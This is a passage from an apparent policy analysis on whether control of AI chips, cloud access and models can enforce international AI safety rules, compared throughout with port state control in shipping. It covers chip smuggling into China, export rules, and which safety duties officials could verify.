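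### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. Specific allegations in indictments and news reports add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected cases, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate anywhere between 10% and 80%.

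Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates a higher total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. The conversion assumes that the gigawatt figure covers only the chips' own power use, so the true number could be lower.

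Rented chips add to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips it uses remotely. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

China's own output is harder to estimate. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to what SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls a conservative estimate. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But a finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which China has trouble producing in quantity.

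Developers also now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 model, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If they were all trained on similar amounts of data, GLM-5.4 would have needed roughly a quarter to three-eighths as much computing power as the larger models. Savings like this let developers train more capable models each year without exceeding a fixed limit on computing power. Regulators could lower the limit, but it would then apply to more ordinary users.

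Smuggling reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A developer that can still find enough chips can pay this premium and keep working. Under the earlier shipping model, it would follow a safety rule to regain legal access only if compliance were less of a burden than the premium and the other drawbacks of smuggling combined, such as unreliable supply.

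### Is computing power still a strong lever?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that restricting access to chips is not the best source of leverage. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did to produce a competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. Countries also benefit from using AI across their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that. Chatham House would keep chip controls but combine them with limits on how people use advanced models and checks on cloud customers, run jointly by several countries.

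Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 seemed to support this. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model matched the best American models, and beat them in some cases, after almost four years of controls. Moonshot also published the model's weights.

The best case on the other side comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. Neither assumption holds, so this is the advantage perfect enforcement could achieve. IFP also expects Huawei's output, even at its peak, to fall well short of Chinese demand. If so, each chip China imports adds to its total instead of replacing one from Huawei.

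Kimi K3's launch also gave some support to this view, because within two days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for lack of computing power. American models have since moved ahead again. On an index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, Mozilla estimated that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine.

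Restricting access to chips is still an effective way to slow a rival, more so than Chatham House acknowledged in April, but it looks less effective at changing a government's mind. A company whose models are nine months behind can lose many of its customers, so it has good reason to comply with a rule if that would restore its access. But a government that rejects a rule on grounds of sovereignty or security may accept a nine-month lag.

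Restricting access to chips also pushes the restricted state to develop its own, which weakens the restrictions over time. DeepSeek and Z.AI have worked with Huawei to train on its chips, and Chan expects the restrictions to widen the gap for now but make China less vulnerable to them later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs at a level close to that of leading Western developers. Port states don't have this problem, because a flag state such as Liberia can't build a substitute for the port of Rotterdam.

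### The countries that control access are also the likeliest to refuse

A MARPOL amendment can reach ships in dozens of countries, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Control over AI is far more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips, but American companies would still own most of the computing power even if the Chinese share were much larger.

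An AI rule would therefore be hard to enforce without American support, and American policy keeps changing. Since January 2025 the United States has announced a worldwide quota system, abandoned it, relaxed some controls on China, drafted and withdrawn another worldwide system, and then tightened controls on rented chips. Chatham House warns that controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. No treaty requires the United States to withhold chips from a country that rejects an AI rule, whereas the Netherlands must apply MARPOL's rules to visiting ships whatever the current Dutch government thinks of them.

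On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on access, which would restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restrictions would cover the weights and source code of models trained on "important data" if the models have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Running such a model in a foreign data centre would count as an export. The commerce ministry said the limits would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

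According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters already have to register any transfer of the listed technologies while the government considers comments on the draft. Earlier revisions of the list did not require this. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. The restrictions would therefore do little to keep models like Kimi K3 from a country that had rejected a rule, unless Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

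The United States has also tried to withhold models. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. China and the United States both cited national security, and neither offered access to countries that met a common safety standard.

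If the United States and China backed the same rule, a third country that rejected it would have almost no other source of advanced chips, large-scale cloud services or the best models. If only one of them backed it, the other could supply the refusing country and gain a customer, much as sanctioned tankers keep operating because some countries still do business with them.

Concentrated control is also open to the kind of abuse Panama alleged against China. The "matching investment" in the March draft had no obvious connection to safety. Saif Khan, a former US national security official now at IFP, said the draft's broad reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. Völkerrechtsblog points out that a country in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier would have had no international forum in which to challenge its position. Outsiders also wouldn't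 easily notice a campaign against one country. Journalists found the surge in Panamanian detentions in public inspection data, but the United States doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual export licences.

### Four refusals compared

If most governments agreed on safety tests for advanced AI models, the effect of withholding access to chips and cloud services from a country that refused the tests would vary greatly by country.

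| Refusing state | What others could withhold | Who could do it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state whose developers rent computing power abroad | Cloud accounts and the best closed models | The United States and the countries where the data centres are | Fast and severe for any large developer; slight for people who use published models |
| A middle power with its own data centres | New chips and foreign investment in data centres | Mainly the United States | Small at first, but large within a few years |
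| China | Chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power | The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Delays of months, and faster development of Chinese chips |
| The United States | Customers, chip manufacturing, chipmaking machines and some raw materials | The EU, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China | Developers comply where they sell; the government probably doesn't change its position |

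The penalty could take effect on the small state as soon as a cloud company closed an account, and the company would lose few customers by enforcing it. But a small state without large developers would have little to gain from rejecting the AI rule, unless it wanted to attract foreign developers, as Liberia attracts Greek shipowners. The November rule applies according to where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by setting up a subsidiary in another country. The developer could still try to hide the connection, as shipowners often do.

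Malaysia is the best recent example of a middle power under pressure. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), more than a third of all approved investment. Six days after the November rule took effect, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised that Malaysia would comply, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That loss is modest for the whole economy, but it would fall on an industry the government wants to expand.

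Malaysia thus accepted a rule that another country wrote alone. But the rule requires it to keep chips away from Chinese companies, and most of the big cloud operators in Malaysia are Western companies that use the chips themselves. A rule that restrained Malaysian developers might meet more resistance.

A middle power that held out could keep using the chips it already had, but it would fall behind quickly. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity grew at the same rate and the country got no more chips, its share of the world total would fall to a sixteenth of its starting level in three years. It could turn to Huawei, but the US government warned in guidance of May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating US export rules. The United States could therefore penalise that option too, though the threat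 would not matter much unless Huawei had chips to spare.

China has already lost legal access to the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them has little force. Supporters of the safety tests would have to offer chips in return for China's agreement. China's reluctance to let its companies buy H200s suggests that it might not want chips on those terms. China could also reasonably doubt that the offer would last. A week after the US administration allowed H200 sales, a US House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of more advanced chips to China for two years and give Congress a say over individual licences.

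An American refusal would be the hardest to overcome. Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands supplies machines needed to make them, so in theory they could stop American developers from expanding. But the Dutch machines contain American parts, Taiwan relies on American military support, and cutting off supplies would badly damage both countries' own companies. China could restrict exports of rare earths and magnets, as it has threatened in other disputes, but the United States would see that as coercion by a rival rather than enforcement of a common rule.

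Access to the European market is a more realistic source of pressure. The EU could require American developers to run the agreed tests, as it already requires them to meet its AI Act, and most would probably do so rather than lose European customers. This would blunt the refusal for models sold in Europe, but it would not cover a model that an American company or the US military used only at home, which might be the most dangerous kind.

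### Can officials check safety duties at the point of access?

The existing controls depend on who owns the customer, how much computing power it gets, where the chips are and what they are for. None of them requires anyone to find out whether a model is safe. Even the simpler facts they rely on have been hard to establish.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a separate case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled auditors by swapping the real servers for substitutes and moving the identification labels onto them. A port inspector may be shown a forged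 certificate, but can still examine the ship because it is in port.

Governments that host data centres may know even less. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers and told parliament on 1 December that "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysia is preparing a law that would make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import. But an analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says some operators provide only the building and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

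AI safety duties differ in how well they suit such checks:

| Duty | What an official could check | Closest shipping equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Locks, networks and access records in the data centre | Fixed equipment, such as segregated ballast tanks |
| Report large training runs | The cloud company's records of chips and hours used | An oil record book, but one kept by someone other than the crew |
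| Test a model for dangerous abilities | The finished model, if the developer gives an evaluator access | A fire drill during an inspection |
| Train the model safely and report accidents | Mostly the developer's own records | Discharges and watchkeeping at sea |

Data-centre security comes closest to ship equipment because the safeguards stay in place and an auditor can inspect them every year. A leaked draft of the Diffusion Rule would have let approved operators build larger data centres in middle-tier countries if they met a demanding US government security standard with annual outside audits, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know*. Like port state control, the draft would have made access depend on a condition that an outsider could verify.

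Tests for dangerous abilities have to come after the chip sale, and the November rule is one way to enforce conditions at that stage. Under the rule, permission depends on how a data centre uses its chips after delivery, and the operator must seek new approval if that use changes. A safety agreement could similarly require operators to stop serving any developer that refused to submit a finished model for testing. Operators would have a strong reason to comply if their next shipment of chips depended on it, but someone would still have to check that they did.
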